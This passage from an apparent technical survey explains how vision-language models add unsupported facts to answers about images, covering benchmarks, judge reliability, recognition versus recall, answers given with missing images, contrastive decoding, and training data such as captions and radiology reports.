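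*SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,025 questions in English and Chinese, each with a single short answer that should not change over time. It pairs a question like "In what year was the person in the image born?" with a simpler one, "Who is the person in the image?", which helps to separate failures of recognition from failures of knowledge. Answers are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 52.8% right and 41.2% wrong, and did not attempt 6.0%. Doubao-vision-pro-128k got only 39.7% right but did not attempt 20.8%, so it gave slightly fewer wrong answers (39.5%) than Gemini, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

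The scores are weak evidence of how often people get wrong answers in ordinary use, because these models date from early 2025 and the researchers had removed any question that all four of their screening models could answer. In November 2026, Min and colleagues tested whether newer, small models could name what SimpleVQA's pictures showed. Qwen3.5-9B did so 44.6% of the time.

The answers in Ma and colleagues' test, VC-VQA, are also short, averaging about three words. Without access to any sources, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.5%. When the researchers supplied the sentence or image containing the answer, accuracy rose above 90%. The models could use the evidence when given it, which is encouraging for systems that look things up.

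Naming the things in the picture raised accuracy by about 39% on questions about details of the user's own photo, but by only about 1% on questions whose answers were in other photos. Similarly, a model that correctly identifies a brand of lasagne may still be unable to report what is printed on the back of the package.

Longer answers need a different kind of scoring. FACTS Multimodal, from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), has 1,522 questions about images. For each one, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked some as essential. An automatic judge then checks each response for coverage (whether it includes the essential facts) and no-contradiction (whether it avoids contradicting the list, common knowledge or the image). A response counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

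This test comes closest to checking everything in an answer, and it can be strict. One model, asked for a detailed description of a mural of the letters A to I, covered all four essential facts, but the judge failed its response for saying the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when it was in black underneath. In another case, a model put a South American butterfly in the wrong genus, and this mistake about the picture led to a false outside claim that the butterfly's likely species were common in Europe.

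Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 46.9%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 46.1% and GPT-5 with 44.1%. GPT-5 contradicted the evidence less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (35% of responses versus 41%) but left out essential facts more often (40% versus 32%). Kaggle, a data-science platform, keeps the private half of the questions and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind (2025). A March 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko still listed Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with 46.86%.

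The test most similar to the lasagne case is GAMUT, from *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,813 questions are about images that come mostly from smart glasses and are often dark, blurred or partly blocked. One question, about a picture of jollof rice, asks what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. Human annotators verified a list of facts that a complete answer should contain, including the order of steps in a process, and fixed rules turn the list into separate checks.

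For each check, a judge decides whether the response meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. With *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* for the number of each verdict, the score is:

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

A response that meets eight checks and misses two scores 8/10, or 0.80. One that meets eight and contradicts two scores (8 − 4)/(8 + 4), or 0.33. Leaving out the cooking time therefore lowers the score much less than getting it wrong, which seems right for anyone who will act on the answer. Chen and colleagues calculate this score separately for critical facts, valuable ones and background, and weight the three results 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 58.7%. It also helped draft the questions and the lists of facts, which could have given it an advantage despite the human checking.

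| Test | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA, February 2025 | Matching one short answer | 52.8%, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| FACTS Multimodal, December 2025 | Including the essential facts with no contradiction | 46.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| GAMUT, August 2026 | A weighted checklist, with penalties for contradictions | 58.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| VC-VQA, November 2026 | Matching one short answer without consulting sources | 57.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

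The percentages measure different things on deliberately hard questions, so they can't be read as a trend. They are also a limited measure of unrequested additions. In GAMUT, an item that isn't on an open-ended list doesn't affect the score. If the user asks only what is in the box, a list of expected facts is unlikely to mention the oven, so a wrong baking time wouldn't contradict anything on the list.

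### Scoring the lasagne answer claim by claim

A full check of the lasagne answer needs the photo, a reference work and the box itself. Suppose that the box, in the part the photo doesn't show clearly, says to bake the lasagne at 200 °C for 60 minutes and that it serves two. The five sentences contain eight claims:

| Claim | Kind | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box holds lasagne | Visible | Photo | True |
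| The lasagne is frozen | Visible | Photo | True |
| It contains spinach | Visible | Photo | True |
| The label is green | Visible | Photo | True |
| It probably serves two | Inference | Serving count on the box | True |
| Lasagne comes from Emilia-Romagna | Outside | Work on Italian food | True |
| Bake at 190 °C | Outside | Maker's instructions | False |
| Bake for 45 minutes | Outside | Maker's instructions | False |

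The visible claims score 4/4, or 100%, and the outside claims score 1/3, or 33%. All eight claims together score 6/8, or 75%, which makes the answer look decent even though its two errors could leave someone with a half-frozen dinner.

A model can also inflate its combined score by adding accurate descriptions of the picture, even if its instructions are wrong. If the model added twelve more true remarks, such as the shape of the logo and the colour of the plate, it would score 18/20, or 90%, but the oven setting would still be wrong.

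The next table shows how the measures would change if the box had matched the model's answer instead. It assumes that the automatic judges make no errors and that FaithScore drops the last three sentences as analytical.

| Measure | Box says 190 °C, 45 minutes | Box says 200 °C, 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRᵢ | No score (0/0) | No score (0/0) |
| FaithScore | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Word overlap with "spinach lasagne" | 0.13 | 0.13 |
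| All claims combined | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Visible claims only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Outside claims only | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Separate rates are a clear improvement, but they still have weaknesses. Three more true facts about Italian cooking would raise the outside rate from 1/3 to 4/6. The rate also depends on how the evaluator splits sentences into claims, and counting the temperature and time as one claim gives 1/2. With so few claims, listing the false ones is probably more useful, starting with any the user might act on.

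Evaluators also won't always have the box. If they have only the photo and a cookbook, they should mark the two baking claims "unknown". Leaving these claims out of the calculation would give the outside claims a score of 1/1, and counting them as false would give 1/3 even if both were correct. Evaluators should therefore report the number of claims they couldn't check next to the rate.

### When the automatic judge is wrong

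Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so nearly all of these methods use models as judges, and these models make mistakes. They can first go wrong when classifying a claim. ChatGPT agreed with human annotators on about 91% of FaithScore's descriptive and analytical labels. If a label is wrong, a visible claim may go unchecked, or an outside claim may be sent to a model that has only the photo to check it against.

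The second is the verdict, which the best entailment model that Jing and colleagues tried got right about 85% of the time. If its errors were independent and equally common on true and false facts, all four true visible claims about the lasagne would pass only about half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). FaithScore's correlation with human judgments was 0.48, well above CHAIR's 0.17 but too weak to conclude much about any single answer. The entailment models date from 2023, and current models would probably do better.

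The FACTS Multimodal judge is more recent but still makes many errors. When Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared it with human annotators, only 63.4% of the contradictions it flagged were real, and it missed about 22% of the real ones. It passed 82.3% of the material that the annotators had found free of contradictions. If that rate held for whole responses on the leaderboard, a model that never contradicted anything would score only about 82% for no-contradiction.

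The same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 64% for coverage. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.4%, so the error rates from the validation sample evidently don't apply exactly here. They are still large enough to make gaps of a few points between models hard to interpret.

Some disagreements come from the reference facts. One FACTS question shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what year "it" was introduced. The human-written list of facts gives 1949. The AI model answered that the locomotive's line dated from 1939 and that this engine was built in 1945, which the judge called a direct contradiction. The two answers may rest on different meanings of "introduced".

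Using several judges helps with random errors. VC-VQA takes a majority vote of three models, though all three are also among the models it tests. Chen and colleagues found that GAMUT's results were robust to the choice of judge, which supports the rankings, but the judges could still share mistakes.

The main worry with the oven setting is that the judge and the model it is grading may make the same mistake. A judge that relies on general knowledge has probably learned much the same typical figures for frozen lasagne as the model, so it will tend to pass a claim of 190 °C for 45 minutes unless someone gives it the maker's instructions.

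## How a model produces facts the image does not show

When a VLM says that lasagne comes from Emilia-Romagna and the photo of the box doesn't show this, it has first recognized the lasagne from the pixels, then recalled what the language model learned about the dish from its training data. Either step can fail. A model can also ignore the picture and continue with whatever usually follows the words so far, which is probably how the oven setting got into the made-up lasagne answer.

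### Recognition and recall, measured separately

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, tested recall separately from recognition. They collected 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, with at least two factual questions about each subject. They first asked each model to name the subject of each picture, and kept only the pictures it identified correctly. Then they asked every question in two forms. One named the subject in text, as in "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?", and the other showed his photo and asked about "the subject of this image".

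| Model | Subjects recognised | Correct when named in text (%) | Correct when shown in a picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP image encoder | 844 | 37.8 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP image encoder | 660 | 37.7 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6 | 43.3 |

Every model did worse when given a picture instead of a name, even though the comparison counted only pictures whose subjects the model could identify. When the question was about a spouse or a parent, models often gave the name of the person in the photo by mistake, as if they had stopped after recognizing that person. Occasionally the picture helped. For example, an athlete in a French national team shirt probably speaks French, which the name alone might not reveal.

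Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, ran a similar comparison on 14 models, asking each 1,000 questions about subjects it had recognised. Eleven recalled less from pictures than their language models did from text. LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped from 30% with text to 19% with pictures, Pixtral-Large from 68% to 56%, and GPT-4o from 77% to 73%. But two Gemma 3 models lost nothing and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained four points, so using pictures doesn't necessarily reduce recall. Venhoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen did better because it was trained on a very large amount of images and text together.

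In newer models, recognition seems to be a weaker step than recall. One part of the test by Ma and colleagues asks for a fact about a person or thing that the question identifies only by how it looks in the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 60.2% of these questions correctly from the picture alone, 88.4% when given the names, and 89.9% when given the sentence containing the answer. Once it had the name, it recalled the fact almost as reliably as it could read it. GPT-5.4 scored 23.8%, 77.0% and 88.9% under the same three conditions. Its low first score may partly reflect a policy of not naming people in photos, since many of the pictures show celebrities. These results fit the finding by Min and colleagues that about three quarters of wrong answers began with a misidentified picture.

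### Why recall from a picture is harder

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and earlier research on text found that much of the retrieval of facts about a named subject happens in the early layers. A name in the text is available from the first layer, but the subject of a picture may become identifiable only halfway through the stack, after the layers that would have retrieved the facts.

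Cohen and colleagues tested this by running LLaVA-1.5-7B on one picture and, at a chosen layer, replacing that picture's image vectors with those from a picture of another subject. When the two subjects were of different kinds, the model always named the new one if the swap came at any layer up to 14, so the earlier layers' work on the first picture did not affect the answer. In swaps between subjects of the same kind, the model began naming the original subject when the swap came at around layer 20. The information that decides the answer therefore passes from the image to the text in the middle of the model's 32 layers, which leaves few layers for recall.

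To find where the subject becomes identifiable, Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers to name it from the model's internal vectors at each layer. In three LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had lost little or no recall, they did well from the start.

They also tried to correct the VLMs' errors. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that it got wrong but its original language model got right, and copied the output of the language model's early layers, computed from the written name, into the VLM. This fixed 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the output to random positions. The early layers clearly matter, but most of the errors remained.

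Other results also suggest that late recognition is only part of the explanation. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied text questions that require one fact to find another, and often got the right answer by feeding a later layer's output back into an earlier layer. The same method fixed only 13% of the LLaVA errors. Cohen and colleagues also looked separately at the subjects that LLaVA-MORE could identify from early-layer information. The gap between text and picture was slightly larger for those subjects (18.2 points versus 15.4 with the CLIP encoder). Cohen and colleagues suggest that a subject's identity was available early but didn't reach the words of the question in time.

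A simpler remedy is to have the model describe the subject in words before it answers. Prompting Pixtral-12B to reason step by step raised its score on picture questions from 36% to 48%, above the 45% that its language model scored on text with the same prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from 73% to 79%, which closed the gap between its picture and text scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell by a point, so this doesn't work for every model.

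The model does something similar in the lasagne answer without being asked to. It names the product in the first sentence, and can then use its own text to recall facts about lasagne. If it had written "moussaka" in the first sentence, the later sentences would probably have been about Greece.

### How often an added fact is right

Suppose a model recognises a product in 98% of clear photos and 75% of poor ones, and recalls a given fact about it correctly 90% of the time when it has recognised the product. If misidentifying the product always leads to a wrong fact, the model gives the right fact for about 88% of clear photos (0.98 × 0.90) and 68% of poor ones (0.75 × 0.90).

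| Outcome | Clear photos (%) | Poor photos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right product, right fact | 88.2 | 67.5 |
| Right product, wrong fact | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Wrong product | 2.0 | 25.0 |

Most errors on clear photos come from recall, so perfect lookup in a reliable source would raise accuracy from 88% to 98%. Most errors on poor photos come from recognition, so a better photo would help more than lookup. Perfect lookup would raise accuracy only from 68% to 75%, and the remaining errors would be accurate facts about the wrong product.

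The assumption about wrong products is too harsh for some facts. With *r* for the recognition rate, *k* for the recall rate, and *g* for the chance that a misidentified product still leads to a correct fact:

P(fact is right) = r × k + (1 − r) × g

If half of the misidentified products are mistaken for another lasagne, the model will still answer Emilia-Romagna for most of them. *g* is then 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, and accuracy on poor photos rises to 79%. For the oven setting, *g* is much closer to zero because the setting varies between brands. Misidentifying a product therefore causes fewer errors about general facts than about facts specific to that product.

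An evaluator should also measure *k* using pictures. If the 90% came from questions that named the product in text, a model whose recall fell by the same proportion as GPT-4o's would recall about 85% from pictures (0.90 × 73/77). That would lower the 88% estimate to 84% and the 68% estimate to 64%.

### When memory overrides the picture

A language prior is a model's tendency to continue with words that are likely given the text alone. It often helps the model write grammatical sentences and supply facts such as the region name Emilia-Romagna. It causes errors when the picture shows something unusual and the model gives the usual answer anyway.

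HallusionBench, from 2024, was an early test of this. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that lists HallusionBench as having 181 hand-altered images with yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4V as the top scorer at 31.4%. Vo and colleagues object that the questions in such tests often contain the false statement, so a wrong answer may come from the wording and not from the model's memory of the subject.

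"Vision Language Models are Biased" tested five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) on altered pictures of familiar things. These included birds with a third leg, dogs with a fifth leg, an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and changed flags, chessboards and optical illusions. The questions were neutral and mostly about counting. All five models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures but averaged only 17.05% on the altered ones, and about 1% on the three-legged birds. Across all the altered pictures, 75.7% of the answers would have been correct for the familiar version.

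That last figure is not conclusive, because a model that miscounts three legs by one will often say two by accident. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the setting had been prompting the familiar answer, although a plain background could also make counting easier. Adding the subject's name to the picture is a cleaner test because it leaves the thing to be counted unchanged, and it lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points.

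The problem persisted into 2026. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored close to 100%. When the models were wrong, they again mostly gave the usual count. Redirecting a model's attention to the relevant part of the image moved its answers towards what the image showed, so the visual information had reached the model but had too little influence on its answers. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that models shown altered images usually gave the expected answer instead of declining to answer or answering unclearly. Showing the original and altered images together partly helped many of them.

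These tests use artificial images made to contradict memory, so we can infer little from their error rates about ordinary photos. The closest everyday equivalent is probably a package that has changed or an unusual version of a familiar product. A model might give the typical number of portions even when the actual number is visible in the photo.

The prior may also gain influence as an answer gets longer. The number of visual tokens is fixed, while the text that conditions the next word keeps growing, and the model wrote most of that text itself. By the fifth sentence about the lasagne, the words "frozen spinach lasagne" are enough to make an oven setting likely, and removing the photo might change little. Some of this is harmless, because a sentence about Italian history no longer depends on the photo. But the model needs the image again if it goes back to describing the package.

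Vo and colleagues found that accuracy on a subset of their questions rose to about 40% as the models used more reasoning tokens, then fell as they used still more. The fall is indirect evidence that models may rely less on the picture as their reasoning gets longer, but they may also reason longest about the questions they find hardest.

### Answers about images that aren't there

The most direct way to see what a model produces without visual evidence is to ask about a picture without attaching one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 such questions in 20 categories, including reading a licence plate and identifying a bird. They counted a response as a "mirage" if it expressed no uncertainty and didn't mention that the image was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirage responses more than 60% of the time on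 average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people.

Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence made mirages more common, and most models then produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces developers use, but adding the text "Number of attachments: 1" to a question raised the rate in the apps to a similar level. This matters to anyone building an assistant, because a failed upload can leave the model with text that refers to a picture but no picture.

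Blank or wrong pictures cause similar failures. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions paired with the right picture, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind, or a wrong one of a different kind. When the picture was black or wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty 76% of the time and GPT-5.4 97% of the time. These rates are the paper's figures multiplied by 4/3, because the paper reports such answers ("mirages") as a share of all inputs, a quarter of which had the right picture.

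These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because the prompt asked for a direct answer and the scoring counted even an accurate description of the wrong picture as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that accepted such descriptions and found a rate of 45% for one smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Asking for a direct answer doubled the rate to 90%.

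The models could often tell that a picture was unsuitable when asked to check. When Miah and colleagues asked them both to answer and to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted 15% of the unsuitable pictures and GPT-5.4 accepted 24%. Weaker models improved much less, and BLIP-2 accepted every unsuitable picture.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model without a usable image answers as if it had the image most likely to accompany the question. The milk or cheese packages people usually photograph have expiration dates, so the model supplies one. This would also explain the impossible date Gemini gave for the non-dairy cheese in VizWiz-LF.

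Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest two possible explanations. The wording of a question may sometimes be enough to suggest an answer, while in other cases the model may build an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist and answer from that. They trained classifiers on the internal vectors of two models to detect mirage-like answers. Given a matched pair of answers to the same question in different words, the best classifiers could tell which was mirage-like more than 90% of the time on some tests. Given single answers from such pairs, simple classifiers at one of the sites they examined scored only 57% to 75%. The internal signal seems real, but the researchers have not tested their two-part explanation by intervening in the models, so it remains a hypothesis.

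Mirages also make test scores hard to interpret. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images and videos from six well-known benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so testing with such a prompt can underestimate how many of a benchmark's questions are answerable from text. Not every test can be answered so well without images. When Ma and colleagues removed the pictures from theirs, average accuracy was about 5%.

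Training can reduce these answers. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on questions paired with the right picture, a blank one and two kinds of wrong one, where refusal was the correct response to all but the right picture. The models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the unsuitable pictures before training and 3% to 18% afterwards. However, some models also refused more questions about suitable pictures, which a blind user would experience as the app rejecting a good photo. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% across four training runs, with a range of 3.5% to 25%.

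### Comparing each word with and without the image

Running the same model with and without the image gives a way to measure how much each word depends on it. For each word (strictly, each token) *tᵢ* in an answer, the score is the log-probability of the word with the image minus its log-probability without it:

s(tᵢ) = log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v, q) − log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, ∅, q)

Here *v* is the image, *q* is the question, and ∅ means no image or a blank one. The earlier words of the answer are the same in both runs. The score is positive if the image made the word more likely and negative if it made the word less likely. Ahmed and colleagues define the same difference for a whole answer, which equals the sum of the scores for its words. One word that depends strongly on the image can give an answer a high total even if several of its sentences don't depend on the image at all.

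The probabilities below are invented to show how the scores behave.

| Word | Probability with image | Probability without image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green", in "The label is green" | 0.80 | 0.10 | +2.08 |
| "Emilia", in "Lasagne comes from Emilia-Romagna" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Portugal", in "Lasagne comes from Portugal" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| "190", with the instructions blurred | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
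| "190", with the instructions legible | 0.95 | 0.30 | +1.15 |
| "fork", when the photo has no fork | 0.02 | 0.10 | −1.61 |

"Emilia" scores zero although it is true. The answer already contains the word "lasagne", which makes "Emilia" likely with or without the photo. The image affected the answer earlier, by leading the model to write "lasagne". "Portugal", which is false, also scores zero, so the measure can't separate true outside facts from false ones.

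It could be very useful for the oven setting, though. The text-only classifier in VizWiz-LF did not separate temperatures the model read from the box from those it guessed, but the two get clearly different scores in the table. An evaluator could therefore check high-scoring numbers against the photo and low-scoring ones against the maker's instructions.

A low score doesn't prove that the model guessed a number. If nearly every frozen lasagne were baked at 190 °C, the model might give "190" a probability of 0.90 without the photo and 0.99 after reading the package correctly, so the score would be only about 0.10. The measure works best when the package shows something a model wouldn't have predicted without the photo.

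It also requires access to the model's word probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide. A rougher alternative is to compare complete answers generated with and without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues labelled an answer mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words. They labelled it non-mirage-like if the model, when given no image, replied that it needed one. When the model gave confident but different answers, they couldn't tell whether it had used the image, so they called the case ambiguous.

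### Contrastive decoding

The same difference can steer a model while it writes. Visual contrastive decoding runs the model on the original image and on a distorted copy, then favours words that the original makes more likely. In a common form, the model chooses its next word *t* using this score, where *v′* is the distorted image and α sets the strength of the correction:

score(t) = log p(t | …, v) + α × [log p(t | …, v) − log p(t | …, v′)]

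With α = 1, this ranks words by p(t | …, v)² / p(t | …, v′). Suppose the lasagne photo shows a napkin beside the box but no fork, and the model has written "Next to the box is a". These probabilities are also invented:

| Next word | Original image | Distorted image | Contrastive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40² / 0.60 = 0.27 |
| napkin | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30² / 0.05 = 1.80 |

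Normally the model would most likely write "fork", because forks often appear next to food. The contrast favours "napkin" because that word's probability depends on details the distortion removed.

Outside information is harder to handle because the contrast can remove it whether or not it is correct. Suppose the model is about to start another sentence, and "Bake" would begin the cooking instructions while "The" would begin another remark about the package. If "Bake" has a probability of 0.40 with the original image and 0.50 with the distorted one, its value is 0.32. If "The" has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, its value is 0.45. The contrast therefore favours the remark about the package, and the user loses the cooking advice. The sentence about Emilia-Romagna could be lost in the same way. That might suit a user who wanted only a description, but it would make the answer worse for one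 who asked about the dish's history.

The method is also weak against the most dangerous guess, a specific detail that can't be read in the image. Suppose the instructions are blurred in the original photo and the model has already written "Bake it at". Distorting the photo further barely changes the probability of "190" or any other temperature, so the contrast leaves their ranking alone and the model still writes 190 °C. Contrastive decoding can make a model less likely to start on a subject that the image doesn't support, but it can't supply a missing number or make the model state that the number is missing.

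Ahmed and colleagues distinguish inventing details in a suitable picture, which they say contrastive decoding can remedy, from answering about an unsuitable picture. As a diagnostic, they also trained a model to increase the difference between its output with a picture and its output with a blank image, for the right picture compared with wrong ones. Its mirage rate stayed close to the original model's. The blank-image term cancels out of that comparison, so the training did not teach the model how to respond to a blank image.

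How much contrastive decoding weakens a model's use of outside knowledge depends on which two runs it compares. Cohen and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Zhu and colleagues for cases where a VLM's visual and textual knowledge conflict. That method uses an adaptive form of contrastive decoding and improved results on InfoSeek, a test of factual questions about pictures, so some forms of contrastive decoding can help with outside facts. The builder of an assistant that both describes and explains could apply the image contrast only to sentences about the picture, but the system would then have to classify each sentence before writing it.

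## How training teaches models to add such facts

A VLM learns to write about pictures from images paired with text, and the text often contains facts that the image doesn't show. Later training and testing may reward the model for answering confidently when it is unsure. The evidence is much stronger for the first cause, largely because of research on chest X-rays, where unsupported statements are easy to find and count.

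### Captions that go beyond the picture

Developers collect millions of image-text pairs from web pages, where people write the text for readers who can also see the rest of the page. Kreiss and colleagues point out that this probably affects even alt text, the description attached to an image for people who can't see it, because its writers know the context too. The survey *Vision Language Transformers* (2023) gives the example of a news photo whose alt text describes a Pakistani worker clearing debris from the Taj Mahal Hotel in Balakot on November 7, 2005. The photo can show a man and some debris, but not the date.

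Training pushes the model to give a high probability to every word of the caption, including the date. If nothing in the image indicates the date, the model can at best learn which dates tend to appear in similar captions. The data doesn't mark which words the image supports, so the same training that teaches the model to write "debris" when the image shows debris also teaches it to supply a plausible date when the image gives no sign of one.

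In *Conceptual Captions* (2018), Sharma, Ding and colleagues tried to fix this by rewriting the captions. Their dataset has about 3.3 million web images, roughly ten times as many as MSCOCO. According to *Conceptual 12M* (2021), they first filtered out unsuitable images and text. A program then replaced names with more general words (both "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" became "actor"), deleted expressions of time and replaced digits with a # sign. The caption about the hotel became "a worker helps to clear the debris".

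According to *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019), at least two of three raters judged 90.3% of a sample of 4,000 cleaned captions to be good. But even a good caption can include facts its image doesn't show. Alt text about Justin Timberlake at a festival in Tennessee became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city", and a photo of a man singing rarely shows that his genre is pop. *Conceptual 12M* later relaxed and simplified the original cleaning pipeline to produce a larger dataset.

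In one set of New York Times captions, 97% contained at least one name. *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (2023) found that replacing names with general words in news and Wikipedia captions also made models better at connecting words with objects in the image. This doesn't show that the models would later invent fewer names and dates, although that seems likely.

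Captions that people write specifically for training have a similar problem. Hodosh and colleagues gave crowd workers pictures without context, assuming they would then describe only what they saw. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, checked this assumption on a later collection of over 30,000 images with five captions each. In one image, a man with his arms crossed and a woman look at each other. The first caption describes roughly that, but the other four add a boss scolding a worker, a talk about job performance, or two employees discussing work.

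van Miltenburg sorted these "unwarranted inferences" into six types:

| What the caption writer inferred | Example |
|---|---|
| Activity | Two people facing each other are having a talk about job performance |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person is African-American, wherever the photo was taken |
| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game |
| Goal | A man is fastening his climbing harness in order to have some fun |
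| Relation | An older person with children nearby is their parent |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer |

The paper gives no overall rate, so its examples show that such inferences occur, but not how often. They aren't limited to English, though. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found them throughout Dutch and German captions, and workers in all three languages suggested that a woman in one photo was a grandmother.

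Collecting several captions for each image should reduce the effect of one worker's odd guess, but it won't help when most workers make the same guess, which was van Miltenburg's main worry about stereotypes. If four out of five captions describe the man as the boss, a model will learn this as a reliable fact about such pictures.

### Questions and answers from a model that couldn't see

Captions teach a model to describe images, but an assistant also needs examples of questions and useful answers. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, generated these examples with a text-only version of GPT-4. For each image, GPT-4 received captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of a box around each one, and it wrote the questions and answers from that text, without the image itself.

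*Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) lists 158,000 samples used to train LLaVA, of three types: conversations, detailed descriptions and "complex reasoning". The reasoning samples were more about what an image implied than what it showed. Going beyond the image was therefore partly a deliberate goal of LLaVA's training, not just a side effect of messy data.

*Large Multimodal Models* (2023) gives an example of the captions GPT-4 received. Five captions describe people with luggage around a vehicle in a parking garage. Two call the vehicle an SUV, another calls it a van, and one adds that the people are packing for a trip. GPT-4 couldn't see the picture to check which vehicle it was. If it wrote a question about the trip, the answer would rest on one caption writer's guess about why the luggage was there.

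*To See is to Believe* (2023) shows several incorrect question-and-answer pairs from LLaVA's data. It had GPT-4V write new pairs while looking at the images, then trained the LLaVA-1.5 design on those instead. Mixing the new data with the old improved results further, so the old samples, which came from a text-only model, still seem to have been useful.

A teacher model that can see the image may pass on problems of its own. GPT-4V included outside information in about half of its answers in VizWiz-LF, and a student model trained on its writing could learn to do the same. GPT-4V may also describe details that the student can't make out. If GPT-4V reads the small print on a box but the student's image encoder blurs it beyond recognition, the student learns to state what small print says without being able to read it.

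One way to avoid this is to match the detail in the training text to what the student can detect in the image. A developer could test the student on each detail in a caption and remove those it consistently gets wrong. The captions would then be shorter, and the student would get less training on fine detail. The developer would also have to repeat the process for a student with an encoder that captures more detail, because the right amount of detail depends on the model.

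### X-ray reports that refer to missing scans

Radiologists usually compare a new chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, so their reports often use words like "unchanged" and "worsened". A model that learns from these reports but receives only the new image will produce the same words with nothing to compare. A single image can't show a change, so any claim of one must come from outside the image. This makes X-ray reports an especially clear example of training text teaching a model to add facts.

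*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) found at least one of 18 comparison keywords in 76.3% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports. This slightly overcounts comparisons, because the keywords also match phrases such as "emphysematous changes", which describe the lungs as they are now.

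The researchers edited 103 reports by hand to remove the comparisons, then used them to train a small language model to mark each word of a report as "keep" or "remove". The model cut the number of keywords in 226,759 reports by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. The researchers also tried having GPT-3 rewrite the sentences that a classifier had flagged, but its rewrites matched the human edits less well (an F1 of 0.56 versus 0.84) and would have cost about $16,560 for the full collection.

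Ramesh and colleagues then retrained an existing report system on the cleaned text. The system builds a report by retrieving whole reports or sentences that fit the image from a collection, so it can mention an earlier scan only if the collection contains such a mention. They scored it against 2,192 test reports from which medical annotators had removed comparisons with earlier scans. The best BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351, a relative gain of 2.6%. Part of this small gain may reflect the lack of comparisons in the test reports. They describe the new reports as having far fewer references to earlier scans, but give no count.

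Deleting words also damaged some sentences. A statement that the outlines of the heart and nearby structures were unchanged became "Cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." The original sentence was unhelpful too, since an unchanged heart may be normal or badly enlarged. Human annotators had instructions to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state, but a program that only deletes words can't do that.

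### Training on corrected lines

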